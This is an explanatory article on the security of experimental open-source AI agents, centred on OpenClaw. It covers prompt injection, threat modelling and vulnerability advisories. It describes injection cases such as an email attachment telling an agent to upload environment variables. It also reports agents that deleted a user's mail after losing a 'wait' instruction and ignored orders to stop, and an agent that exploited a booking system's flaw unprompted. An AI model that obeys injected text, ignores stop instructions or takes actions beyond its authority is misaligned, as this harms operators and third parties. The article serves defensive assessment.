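# Security of experimental open-source AI agent tools: how they fail and how to assess them

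## What experimental agent software is and how text becomes action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent treats some of the model's output as instructions to run a command, open a web page or send a message. It then feeds the result back to the model, which chooses the next action. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into planning, memory and tool use. According to the paper, risk grows at the tool-use stage, because that is where a reasoning error or a planted instruction becomes a real change to files, accounts or devices.

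Since 2023, volunteers and companies have published many agents as open-source software that anyone can run at home. The operator, the person who installs and configures an agent, often gives it a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a folder of files, a browser with logged-in accounts and a messaging account for receiving orders. The best-known of these agents is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Its internals are unusually well documented, so it is the worked example here.

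### One request, from message to result

Suppose an operator sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking for a list of the files in a project folder. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) maps the components that handle such a message, and OpenClaw's developers describe the sequence in *Agent loop*.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects one messaging platform to the rest of the program. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, works out which conversation the message belongs to and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway is a long-running process that authenticates whatever connects to it and routes work between the program's other parts. It queues messages within a conversation so that two runs cannot overwrite each other's records.

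The agent runtime then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. It contains OpenClaw's base instructions, the instruction files of any installed skills, the operator's standing notes, the earlier conversation and the new message. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that extends the agent. The model has no information about the task beyond this text and its training. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls assembling this text the most consequential engineering decision in an agent.

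When a conversation outgrows the context window, OpenClaw compacts the older material, and instructions can disappear in the process. The developer Simon Willison reproduces one case in Willison (2026), *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*. A user named Summer Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. The agent lost the instruction and began deleting mail. Messages telling it to stop had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it. The failure involved no attacker and happened because the instruction to wait existed only as text in the context window, with no code to enforce it.

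Once the context is assembled, the runtime sends it to the model, which may run on a company's servers or on the operator's own hardware. The model replies with either plain text, which becomes an answer to the user, or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For the file listing, the model names the shell tool and supplies the ordinary listing command as its argument. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives almost exactly this example.

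Before a tool runs, the runtime compares the call's arguments with the tool's schema, which declares the fields the tool accepts and their types. Plugins can register code to inspect the call and block it. File reads and web fetches then run inside the runtime, while a shell command on the operator's machine goes back through the gateway to a separate local execution process. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, that process compares the command's text with a list of allowed commands, looks up whether an approval exists, and then executes the command. If the operator has switched on a sandbox, the command runs inside a container, which limits what it can reach. Otherwise it runs directly on the machine.

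All of these checks concern the call's form or permissions, and none establishes who originated the call. The permission stage can also be very loose, since OpenClaw's default for a single trusted operator lets commands run on the machine without an approval prompt.

Finally, the runtime trims the command's output if it is too long, records it in the transcript and sends the updated context back to the model. The model reads the file names and writes a reply, which is sent through the channel. A longer task repeats the middle steps many times, and the default time limit for a single model attempt is 48 hours. The transcript stays on disk, and the runtime uses it to build later context windows. Jin and colleagues point out that an error or an injected instruction can therefore persist after the conversation in which it arrived and affect later ones.

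### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The operator writes only some of the text in the context window, but any of that text can influence the next tool call. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not give.

In direct injection, the attacker addresses the agent, usually by sending it a message. The January 2026 *Security* page for Clawdbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw, describes two attempts by testers. On the first day, one tester asked the bot to list everything in its owner's home directory and share the result, and the bot posted the whole directory structure to a group chat. Another told the bot that its owner might be lying and encouraged it to search the disk for clues. Neither attempt needed a software bug. The developers wrote that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

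Indirect injection comes through content the agent reads during a task. Shan and colleagues describe a developer who receives an email with a project report attached. The report contains instructions, disguised as a system notice, to collect the machine's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, and upload them to an outside server. When the developer asks the agent to summarise the report, the agent opens the file and its contents enter the context window as the result of a tool call. The model's next output may then be a command that carries out the instructions, as happened with some of the models Shan and colleagues tested.

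The attacker in this case never contacted the agent, so a strict list of permitted senders would not have helped. The February 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security* likewise states that even an agent that answers only to its operator remains exposed through search results, web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs.

Once an injected instruction has become a tool call, it is hard to detect because the call has the right format and comes from the right model in the right conversation. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the runtime has no basis for distinguishing it from a call the operator intended. They call the corruption of the model's context "context manipulation" and added it as a separate stage because MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intrusion techniques, has no equivalent. An attacker can complete this stage without running any code or defeating any control.

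Security engineers call the underlying problem a "confused deputy", a term that predates AI agents and describes a program that holds authority from one party and mistakenly uses it on behalf of another. Suppose an attacker wants a private key stored on the operator's laptop. The attacker's own account can't access the file, but the agent's process can, because it runs under the operator's account. If the attacker can get the agent to read the file and email it, the operating system allows the read because the operator's account has access to the file, and the mail service sends the message because the operator is logged in.

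OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority delegated to that agent. Indirect injection extends that group to anyone who can write something the agent will read.

In conventional software, a programmer can often fix a confused deputy by recording who made each request and applying that person's rights to it. This is hard to do with agents because the operator's request, a skill's instructions and a stranger's email all reach the model as one body of text, and a tool call carries no reliable record of which passage prompted it. Developers can wrap outside material in warnings, as OpenClaw does, but the protection depends on the model following them. The February documentation describes system-prompt rules as "soft guidance only" and leaves enforcement to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and sender lists.

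Stronger models help because they may follow fewer injected instructions. In a post of 30 January 2026, quoted in Tsai's *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), Steinberger recommended strong models and called prompt injection "an industry-wide unsolved problem". The agent has the same authority whichever model it runs, so an injection that succeeds can do the operator just as much harm.

### What the label "experimental" tells a user

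The label "experimental" on ordinary software warns that features may change or break. The history of LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, shows that the label can mean much more.

On 21 July 2023, LangChain's co-founder Harrison Chase submitted a change titled *remove CVEs (#8092)*. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The change moved all the code with CVEs into `langchain.experimental`, and Chase described it as making "zero changes to functionality". LangChain's migration note referred to experimental components "or components with vulnerability issues". In a public discussion of the plan, LangChain's developers said one reason for it was the risk that people would mistake such code for production-ready software.

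Separating the risky code was sensible, and the developers were open about why they did it. But the label now covered both unfinished research and working code with published security holes, and users could not tell from the package's name alone which of the two a given feature was.

PALChain, one of the features that moved, answers mathematical questions by having a model write a Python program and then running it. A user could therefore run hostile code on the server by phrasing a question so that the model wrote that code. PALChain tried to prevent this by parsing the program before running it and rejecting import statements and calls to four blocklisted functions. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that the blocklist omitted a built-in Python function that could load other modules without an import statement. They reported the flaw on 1 September 2023, and a day later LangChain put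 a warning on the experimental package's download page. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2023-44467 Detail* (2023), classes the flaw as a bypass of the fix for an earlier one. LangChain responded with a longer blocklist, but PALChain still ran code written by a model.

The same researchers found a second flaw that October. NVD's *CVE-2023-46229 Detail* (2023) places it in the main LangChain library and classes it as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make requests on their behalf. People sometimes list it with the first flaw as a code-execution bug in the experimental package, but only the first is one. LangChain's loader could read a list of web addresses from an outside site and fetch every page on it without checking where the addresses led, so a hostile list could send it to pages inside a company's private network. Palo Alto Networks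 added that an attacker might go from there to running code, but only with a second weakness, such as a badly designed internal service. LangChain fixed the flaw by letting users restrict which domains the loader may visit.

The worse flaw was in code labeled experimental, but the other was in the package developers were supposed to rely on, which the label did not cover.

OpenClaw's wording has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026 its developers described it on its *Security* page as "both a product and an experiment" and said that no "perfectly secure" setup existed. Both phrases remained after the project was renamed, and in a longer OpenClaw version of the page. The current version no longer uses the word "experiment". It opens by stating that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults" and tells operators who keep to them that they are "in good shape".

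Those defaults mostly govern who can reach the agent, rather than what it may do once reached. On a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and groups need an entry on an allowlist. According to the February 2026 documentation, sandboxing was opt-in and host commands needed no approval unless the operator configured it. The current trust model still permits host commands without approval prompts by default, so the new wording does not mean that the agent now asks before it acts.

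The label "experimental" describes the developers' confidence in the software. It means users can expect failures and can't assume that anyone has tested the software for serious use. Neither the label nor its removal shows which known flaws the current version contains, what the agent may do without asking, or whether anyone will fix a flaw that a stranger reports.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw 2.0

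AutoGPT, an earlier open-source agent that used a model to pursue a goal over many steps, drew wide attention in April 2023. OpenClaw appeared two and a half years later, and O'Reilly's account of it compares the two surges of interest. OpenClaw changed its name repeatedly, so advisories, tutorials and packages from its first months may use any of several names for it. Willison (2026) recovered the dates from the revision history of the project's README file, its public front page.

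| Date | Name | The README's description |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | WhatsApp relay |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | WhatsApp gateway for AI agents |
| 19 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | Personal AI assistant |
| 4 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT, then Clawdbot | Personal AI assistant |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | Personal AI assistant |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | Personal AI assistant |

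The right-hand column matters more for security than the names do, because it shows that a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages became a general assistant in under four weeks. The change to Moltbot followed a trademark request from Anthropic, whose model Claude had inspired the original pun. Steinberger dropped Moltbot three days later because, according to OpenClaw, the name was awkward to say.

OpenClaw was adopted far more widely than the word "experiment" suggests. In the project's renaming announcement, Steinberger called it a "weekend project" and reported more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and two million visitors in one week. Willison counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors on 15 February, the day he noted that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and handing the project to a foundation. By 2 March, GitHub showed 247,000 stars. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to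 installations, so they measure interest and are weak evidence of how many people gave the agent access to their email. DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed* reported millions of installations within days. It also reported that hobbyists rushed to buy Mac Mini computers so they could run their agent on a separate machine, which suggests that at least some early users took the risk seriously.

Imitators soon followed. By late February, Willison thought "Claw" was becoming the general term for agents that run on personal hardware, take instructions through messaging apps and schedule their own tasks. One such agent, NanoClaw, had a core of about 4,000 lines of code and ran everything in containers by default, so the direct host access that OpenClaw allows is a design choice.

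In late January, one of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was too dangerous for anyone who did not understand how to run a command line. The developers have since worked to attract those users. OpenClaw 2.0, which InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) identifies as version 2026.8.1, came out on 30 August 2026. Its first-time setup uses the AI subscriptions, access keys and local models already on the computer, and the user can finish it by talking to the agent. This removes much of the work that used to put off inexperienced users. By the time of the release, researchers had already filed hundreds of security advisories against the project.

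Rapid development also makes the software harder to assess. Before version 2.0, according to OpenClaw's release announcement, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. Version 2.0 combined more than 16,000 proposed code changes from 933 contributors, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. A security review of OpenClaw from July 2026 therefore describes a program that has since changed in almost every part.

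## Defining what the agent may be trusted with

An assessment starts with a threat model, a short document that lists what an agent can read and do, who might misuse it and what damage would follow. Testing comes later, because a tester who sees an agent email a file to a stranger can call that a failure only if someone has decided the agent must not do it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there.

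### Writing the inventory

The inventory begins with every route by which text reaches the context window and the people who can write to each one. The list of people allowed to give the agent orders leaves some of them out. OpenClaw's developers distinguish between who may trigger the agent and what input the model then receives. By default, that input includes quoted replies, thread history and forwarded text from people who are not on the allowlist, so in a group chat with one permitted sender, the model can receive text from a dozen people.

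The next things to list are data and credentials. OpenClaw's developers publish a map of where credentials are stored on disk, including the WhatsApp login, the keys for model providers and an optional file of other secrets. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) adds places that are easy to forget, such as old conversation logs and browser profiles with cookies for sites where the operator is logged in. Each entry should record what the credential opens. A mailbox password, for example, can open more than the mail, because password resets for the operator's other accounts are sent there.

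For each tool, the operator should write down everything the agent could do with it, which can go well beyond the tool's purpose. A web tool is meant for reading pages, but the address it requests can contain a stolen password, which the receiving server will log.

The operator then marks the actions that nobody can undo. A backup may restore a deleted file, but nothing can unsend an email or make a leaked key secret again. Some of these actions happen without an attacker, as when Summer Yue's agent deleted mail after losing the instruction to wait. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) describes another case, from August 2026, in which an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and, unprompted, exploited it to jump the queue. The inventory should therefore also list other people's systems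 that the agent can reach in the operator's name.

OpenClaw's trust model suggests working through the list by first deciding who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and then assuming that the model can be manipulated. Assessing each tool under that assumption means asking what a stranger could do with it if the model completely obeyed the stranger's text.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

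Some combinations of entries are much worse than others. Willison (2025) identified three capabilities in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could carry data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. A single email tool can provide all three, since it can read a private mailbox, anyone can write to that mailbox, and the tool can send messages.

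Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. Many vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95 percent of injection attacks, but Willison argues that 95 percent is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

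- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session means a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously, and it needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that receives spam containing instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can drop [A] by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or drop [B] by running it in a test environment with no real mail. To limit [C], the developer can let the bot send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could research on the open web first, then lose the ability to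 communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

An agent that can read web pages and write to a folder but can't send anything out lacks one part of the trifecta. An attacker has no way to steal the files, but a web page could still contain instructions to delete them. Willison acknowledged this limit of the trifecta in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and welcomed Meta's rule because "changing state" covers destruction as well as theft.

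The rule restricts this agent only if the folder counts as sensitive. If the folder holds the source files of a public website, the agent has [A] and [C] without [B] and passes, yet a stranger can still wipe the site. Willison, posting on Hacker News as simonw, wrote that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark this pair as safe. An exception for it would complicate the rule. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the "highest impact consequences" of injection, and states that it does not cover agents' own mistakes, so Yue's agent would have needed a different safeguard even if every email in the inbox had been trustworthy.

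Memory also causes trouble because the rule applies to one session at a time. On Monday, an agent with no private data might read a web page and save a note about it. On Tuesday, it might read the note while working in the operator's accounts. Tuesday's session seems to have no untrusted input, but a stranger may have written part of the note. For this reason, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds persistent memory to the trifecta as a fourth element. An operator applying the Rule of Two should count memory as [A] if any session that handles strangers' text can write to it.

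Ordinary uses easily fail the test. The announcement of OpenClaw 2.0 suggests an agent that watches an inbox for school emails and reports the important ones on Telegram. This use can satisfy the rule if the agent can message only its operator, but according to the current *Security* page, an agent with the message tool can by default send messages across conversations and messaging services. In the announcement's second example, the agent searches the operator's email for a receipt and sends the answer to the operator's brother. The announcement advertises the lack of any further step ("The Claw just does it"), although the task has all three properties.

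### A worked example

Suppose an assistant runs on a laptop under the operator's own account and takes instructions through a Telegram chat that only the operator can use. It can read, send and permanently delete mail, fetch any web page and run any shell command, all without approval. The shell has internet access. Strangers can put text into two of the assistant's inputs, incoming mail and web pages.

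In the table below, each number is one path from a stranger's text to a harmful action.

| Harmful action | Tool used | From an email | From a web page | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward private data | Send mail | 1 | 2 | No |
| Write to contacts in the operator's name | Send mail | 3 | 4 | No |
| Erase messages | Delete mail | 5 | 6 | No |
| Put private data in a requested web address | Web tool | 7 | 8 | No |
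| Upload private files | Shell | 9 | 10 | No |
| Delete or overwrite files | Shell | 11 | 12 | Only from a backup |

On path 7, for instance, a stranger sends an invoice with instructions hidden in its text. The assistant looks up an account number in the mailbox, then requests a page on the stranger's site with the number at the end of the URL, all without sending an email or running a command.

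The operator can now remove one permission at a time and count again. The middle column of the next table shows the results if removing a tool also removes the ability it gave the agent. But the shell can download pages and read the mail password saved on the laptop, so the right-hand column shows the results when the agent can use the shell in place of the missing tool.

| Permission removed | Paths left if the ability goes too | Paths left if the shell can replace it |
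|---|---:|---:|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Reading mail from unlisted senders | 6 | 12 |
| Sending mail | 8 | 12 |
| Deleting mail | 10 | 12 |
| Web tool | 5 | 10 |
| Shell | 8 | 8 |

If the agent has an unrestricted shell on the laptop, the shell is the permission to remove first, because while it remains, removing the web tool achieves little and the restrictions on mail achieve nothing. Without such a shell, the web tool is the best thing to remove, going by the middle column, since it can both bring in untrusted content and send data out.

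The counts also weight all paths equally, which understates the risk of the shell. A shell command can reach every file the operator can, including the agent's own configuration. OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can modify that configuration as a trusted operator. A stranger whose text controls an unrestricted shell could therefore gain a trusted operator's control and restore the removed permissions.

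Removing both the shell and the web tool leaves three paths, all starting from email: forwarding private data, writing to contacts and erasing messages. Having the operator confirm every outgoing message closes the first two, and replacing deletion with archiving closes the third. Confirmation works only if the operator reads the drafts, and Meta warns that people click through such prompts blindly. The agent can still summarise mail, write drafts and tidy the inbox. For web research, the operator could run a second agent with no access to the mailbox, the shell or any private files.

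### Checking the inventory for gaps

Public catalogues of attacks help operators find things they have forgotten. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE (2026) mapped four OpenClaw incidents and demonstrations to ATLAS in February 2026 and added seven techniques. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the mapping let the team identify the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. The most common were prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration.

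To use the catalogue as a checklist, the operator looks for the inventory entry that each technique would exploit. If there is none, either the technique doesn't apply or the inventory is incomplete. For example, MITRE's table includes poisoning an agent's memory, but the worked example does not list memory as an input. If the assistant saves notes and reads them back later, memory is a third input that could lead to each of the six harmful actions, and the count rises from 12 to 18. Switching off the web tool would then not remove instructions that the assistant had already saved from a web page.

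MITRE's table also lists malicious skills, which run with all of the agent's privileges, and the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration. The example would need a line for each installed skill and another for the configuration file.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, reworded the list and applied it to OpenClaw. Several headings in that version describe a missing control, such as human approval, separation of privileges or monitoring while the agent runs. Monitoring is also missing from the example, which doesn't show how the operator would find out that someone had used path 7. Adding a column for the log or alert that would reveal the use of each path would fix this.

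Agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a weakness listed in both probably comes from a single assessment. MITRE's descriptions of OpenClaw's weaknesses repeat, in several places word for word, those that Palo Alto Networks had published eleven days earlier.

MITRE's suggested mitigations also need some judgement. MITRE recommends "Generative AI Guardrails" for many techniques, a category that includes the filters Willison distrusts. It lists mitigations for sandbox escape and changes to the agent's configuration as still under investigation. ATLAS describes adversaries, so it does not readily cover an agent that deletes an inbox by mistake.

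### Where OpenClaw draws the boundary

An operator can then compare the inventory with what the software's developers promise to protect. OpenClaw's developers support one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who don't trust one another need separate gateways, preferably under separate system accounts or on separate machines.

The label that separates one conversation from another only routes messages and doesn't protect a conversation from other users of the gateway. By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. If a company lets everyone on its Slack workspace message one such agent, any of them could steer it towards files that only one of them should see.

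OpenClaw 2.0 made sharing easier by letting an administrator invite colleagues into a live session, with access ranging from read-only to full participation. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* covers the feature under the heading "Sharing is not a security boundary", and OpenClaw's trust model likewise describes its named roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

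OpenClaw runs host commands without approval by default, which its developers call "intentional UX", a choice they made for the operator's convenience. Elsewhere, they recommend this mode for machines that are "already externally sandboxed or deliberately trusted", and an automatic reviewer for companies. A laptop with a fresh installation meets that description only if its owner has sandboxed it or deliberately decided to trust it.

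The project's pages also give conflicting accounts of the defaults. OpenClaw's public trust page says that the agent refuses commands missing from an allowlist unless the user approves them. But an April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running without approval as "now the default", which suggests that the developers changed the setting without updating the trust page. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* labels a Docker sandbox as the default in its diagram, but TechSpot reported that sandboxing was still off by default in version 2.0. Operators should therefore check the settings on their installed copy. OpenClaw's built-in security audit reports the no-approval setting, though as a general warning rather than a bug.

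The "conservative defaults" that the developers advertise concern who can reach the agent, with exceptions they list. Container images accept connections from the network by default, and a few workplace channels trust every member of the workspace. The agent itself starts with wide access, although the developers advise starting with "the smallest access that still works" and widening it later. They publish a stricter configuration that blocks the shell and file tools, but a new user has to know it exists.

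The Register made a similar complaint about version 2.0, calling the release glitter on a "slow-burning security dumpster fire". Its objections included the disabled sandbox and a new store for passwords and keys that does not encrypt them on disk, according to the machine-written summary in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The headline is unfair to some real improvements. TechSpot reported that version 2.0 keeps requested credentials out of the chat history and the model's context, and Help Net Security reported that setup now stops an installation that would expose OpenClaw to a network without authentication. However, neither change would remove any of the twelve paths in the worked example.

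### Whether prompt injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers close some security reports without action, including reports of "prompt-injection-only chains". This is the trust model's term for attacks in which injected text causes harm without bypassing a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. For example, if text on a web page leads the agent to run a command that its settings allow, the maintainers do not treat the result as a vulnerability. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's security policy excluded "Prompt injection attacks" altogether.

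The maintainers argue for a written trust model partly because of their workload. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the founder of OpenClaw counts 1,309 security advisories filed between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the project closed 746 as invalid. Some reports showed only that the agent could run commands, which it is designed to do. The written trust model gave the maintainers a way to tell a broken boundary from expected behaviour.

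A better argument than workload is that developers can repair a check that failed to stop an action, but no check has failed when the model follows a stranger's instructions and uses a permission the operator granted. Blocking one wording of the attack leaves many others. Publishing an advisory for each wording that works would make it harder to notice the authentication bugs and sandbox escapes that a new release can fix.

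The post also responds to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The founder objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. According to the post, OpenClaw "is built for one trusted person per agent." The objection about disabled guardrails is reasonable, but the rest is less convincing because a default installation also runs shell commands without approval and outside a sandbox.

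The "one trusted person" rule also doesn't help with indirect injection, because it restricts only who may give orders. An operator can follow the rule exactly and still have all twelve paths from the worked example. Palo Alto Networks made this criticism in January, arguing that OpenClaw had no enforceable boundary between untrusted content and powerful tools.

OpenClaw's threat model gives direct prompt injection its highest priority and rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk. In one of its three main attack chains, an agent follows instructions on a poisoned page and data leaves the machine. That chain needs no bypass, so a report demonstrating it could be closed without action. The two positions are compatible, since the threat model ranks dangers and the other document sorts bug reports, but a user who reads only the second could easily miss the danger. The distinction isn't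 always clear in practice. GitLab's advisory database includes an OpenClaw entry whose summary describes unintended tool use as a possible result of prompt injection.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form becomes a command to a database. Developers treat SQL injection as a vulnerability in the application, so by analogy an agent that lets a stranger's email become a shell command is also defective. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping database commands separate from data, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model. OpenClaw's developers still control what happens when the model follows an injected instruction, and their threat model recommends checking sensitive actions before they run and limiting which web addresses the agent may fetch.

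The maintainers' rule is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but it is much harder to defend when the defaults leave the shell open, because operators then bear the remaining risk and may not know they have accepted it. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), credited the project with trying to keep users alert but thought most average users were unlikely to fully understand the problems. Operators should therefore include injection-only paths in their threat models whether or not the project accepts reports about them. The project's advisories will mostly omit these paths, however common or damaging they are.

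## Reading a project's vulnerability record and audits

A project's public vulnerability record shows some of what has already gone wrong with an agent. It consists mainly of advisories, notices that each describe one vulnerability, its severity and its fix. It also includes the code changes behind those fixes and the results of any outside audit. An operator who reads the record before testing can start with the parts of the program that have failed repeatedly.

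### How to read an advisory

One OpenClaw entry in GitLab's advisory database describes a path traversal flaw, in which a caller could send the gateway a crafted session name that made it read or write files outside the transcript folder. According to the entry, the attacker has to log in to the gateway with its token or password, and by default the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine. The flaw is therefore a small risk for someone who runs OpenClaw alone on a laptop with default settings, but a much larger one for a company that has opened the gateway to its network and shared the token among staff, since any employee with the token could exploit it.

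The operator checks the record for the affected versions, the component, what an attacker must already have, and the first fixed version, then compares these details with the installed copy and the inventory from the threat model. A severity rating can't replace that comparison, because whoever assigned it didn't know how this operator had set up the agent. Steinberger also warned in *State of the Claw*, a talk about running the project, that severity scores alone don't show whether a flaw can be exploited.

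The code change behind a fix is often public too, and readers can learn from how much code it adds and removes even if they can't follow every line. When OpenClaw's developers fixed one way of escaping the sandbox, they added 691 lines and removed six. The fix was almost all new code because the earlier version passed container settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. Older versions therefore lack this protection entirely.

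### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, examined OpenClaw's record as a whole, covering 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system that failed. For representative cases, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the underlying mistake in each.

The classification has two axes. One lists ten attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can interact with the system. The other lists six stages of an attack: getting in, manipulating the context, executing actions, stealing credentials, gaining privileges and doing the final damage. A grid shows the stages at which each surface is useful to an attacker. For instance, a flaw in a messaging channel mostly helps an attacker get in, while a flaw in the gateway can help with execution, credential theft and gaining privileges.

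The table gives the counts at two dates.

| Attack surface | What it covers | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gateway | Connections, logins and permissions | 40 | 121 |
| Channels | Messages from chat platforms | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Rules on which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Passing the model's tool calls to tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | The sandbox | 17 | 39 |
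| Skills and plugins | Installing and loading extensions | 7 | 28 |
| Context window | Text that reaches the model | 5 | 11 |
| Three other surfaces | Host system, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

The gateway and the channels account for just over half of the April total. The gateway also has the largest number of serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high, or 45 percent of its advisories. The container boundary has far fewer advisories, but 41 percent of them are rated critical or high. Command policy's share shrank, and it fell from first place to third, because researchers found more flaws elsewhere. Its own count rose from 46 to 77, so the lower ranking doesn't show that the command filter became safer.

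Anyone quoting the paper should check which total a number belongs to. The detailed analysis is presented as covering all 470 advisories, but parts of it still use the February counts: 35 for channels, 40 for the gateway and seven for skills. For example, the 13 channel advisories that the paper attributes to one mistake are out of 35, not 119.

Identifiers also need checking, because sources can use the same one for different flaws. The paper uses the identifier beginning GHSA-r5h9 for a flaw in the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, while Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* uses it for a flaw involving Nostr, a different messaging system. To find out whether an installed version has a particular fix, an operator should read the advisory itself.

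### Trust decided at each call site

The study's main finding is that OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each call site (each place in the code where one part of the program calls another) instead of through a common layer that controlled permissions. Each of the 15 channel adapters had its own code for recognising a permitted sender, and developers working on different adapters made the same mistake of relying on a name that the sender could change. This mistake led to the 13 advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13.

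The design also makes flaws easier to combine. In one chain, an attacker could get the agent to send the gateway's token to an outside server, use the token to log in, and rewrite the rules on which commands needed approval. The developers had rated each flaw separately as moderate or high, but together the flaws let an attacker go from a tool call to running arbitrary commands on the operator's machine.

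It helps to read all the advisories for an installed version together, because one flaw may satisfy another's preconditions. The transcript flaw in GitLab's database, for example, looks harmless to anyone who has kept the gateway token secret, until another advisory for the same version describes a way to steal the token.

A bug in a shared check would affect every channel at once, but developers would have to fix it only once, and auditors would know where to look. The project's vulnerability record supports a shared check, because under the existing design the same error kept appearing in new places.

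### What a count of advisories measures

Researchers produced 73 of the 470 advisories by 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 between the start of March and 15 April. The rate rose from about four a day to twelve or thirteen, then fell to about five. These changes are much more likely to reflect how many people were examining OpenClaw's code than how dangerous the code was.

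People who looked for vulnerabilities in OpenClaw had career and commercial reasons to do so. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, writes that every CVE against the project is "a career trophy". Fort co-founded the security company AISLE, and the title of Fort's post advertises it as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Vincent Koc, now the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, says that Steinberger had ignored him and that security was a way to get noticed. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the first wave of disclosures as a coordinated audit, but Fort's list of credits suggests that many people were working separately. AISLE had 15 credits, an account in Koc's name had nine, and contributors outside the top six shared 31.

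A short vulnerability record can mean that nobody has looked for flaws. It can also omit flaws inherited from another project. The Chinese security company 360 confirmed 23 vulnerabilities across OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, and its *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* describes "security debt" spreading from the original to its derivatives. Someone considering a derivative with no advisories of its own should read OpenClaw's and check whether the derivative has adopted the fixes.

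The count also depends on which reports the maintainers accept. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the 470 advisories they studied as "filed", but they are almost certainly the published ones. OpenClaw had received 1,309 reports by 30 April and published only 535 of them.

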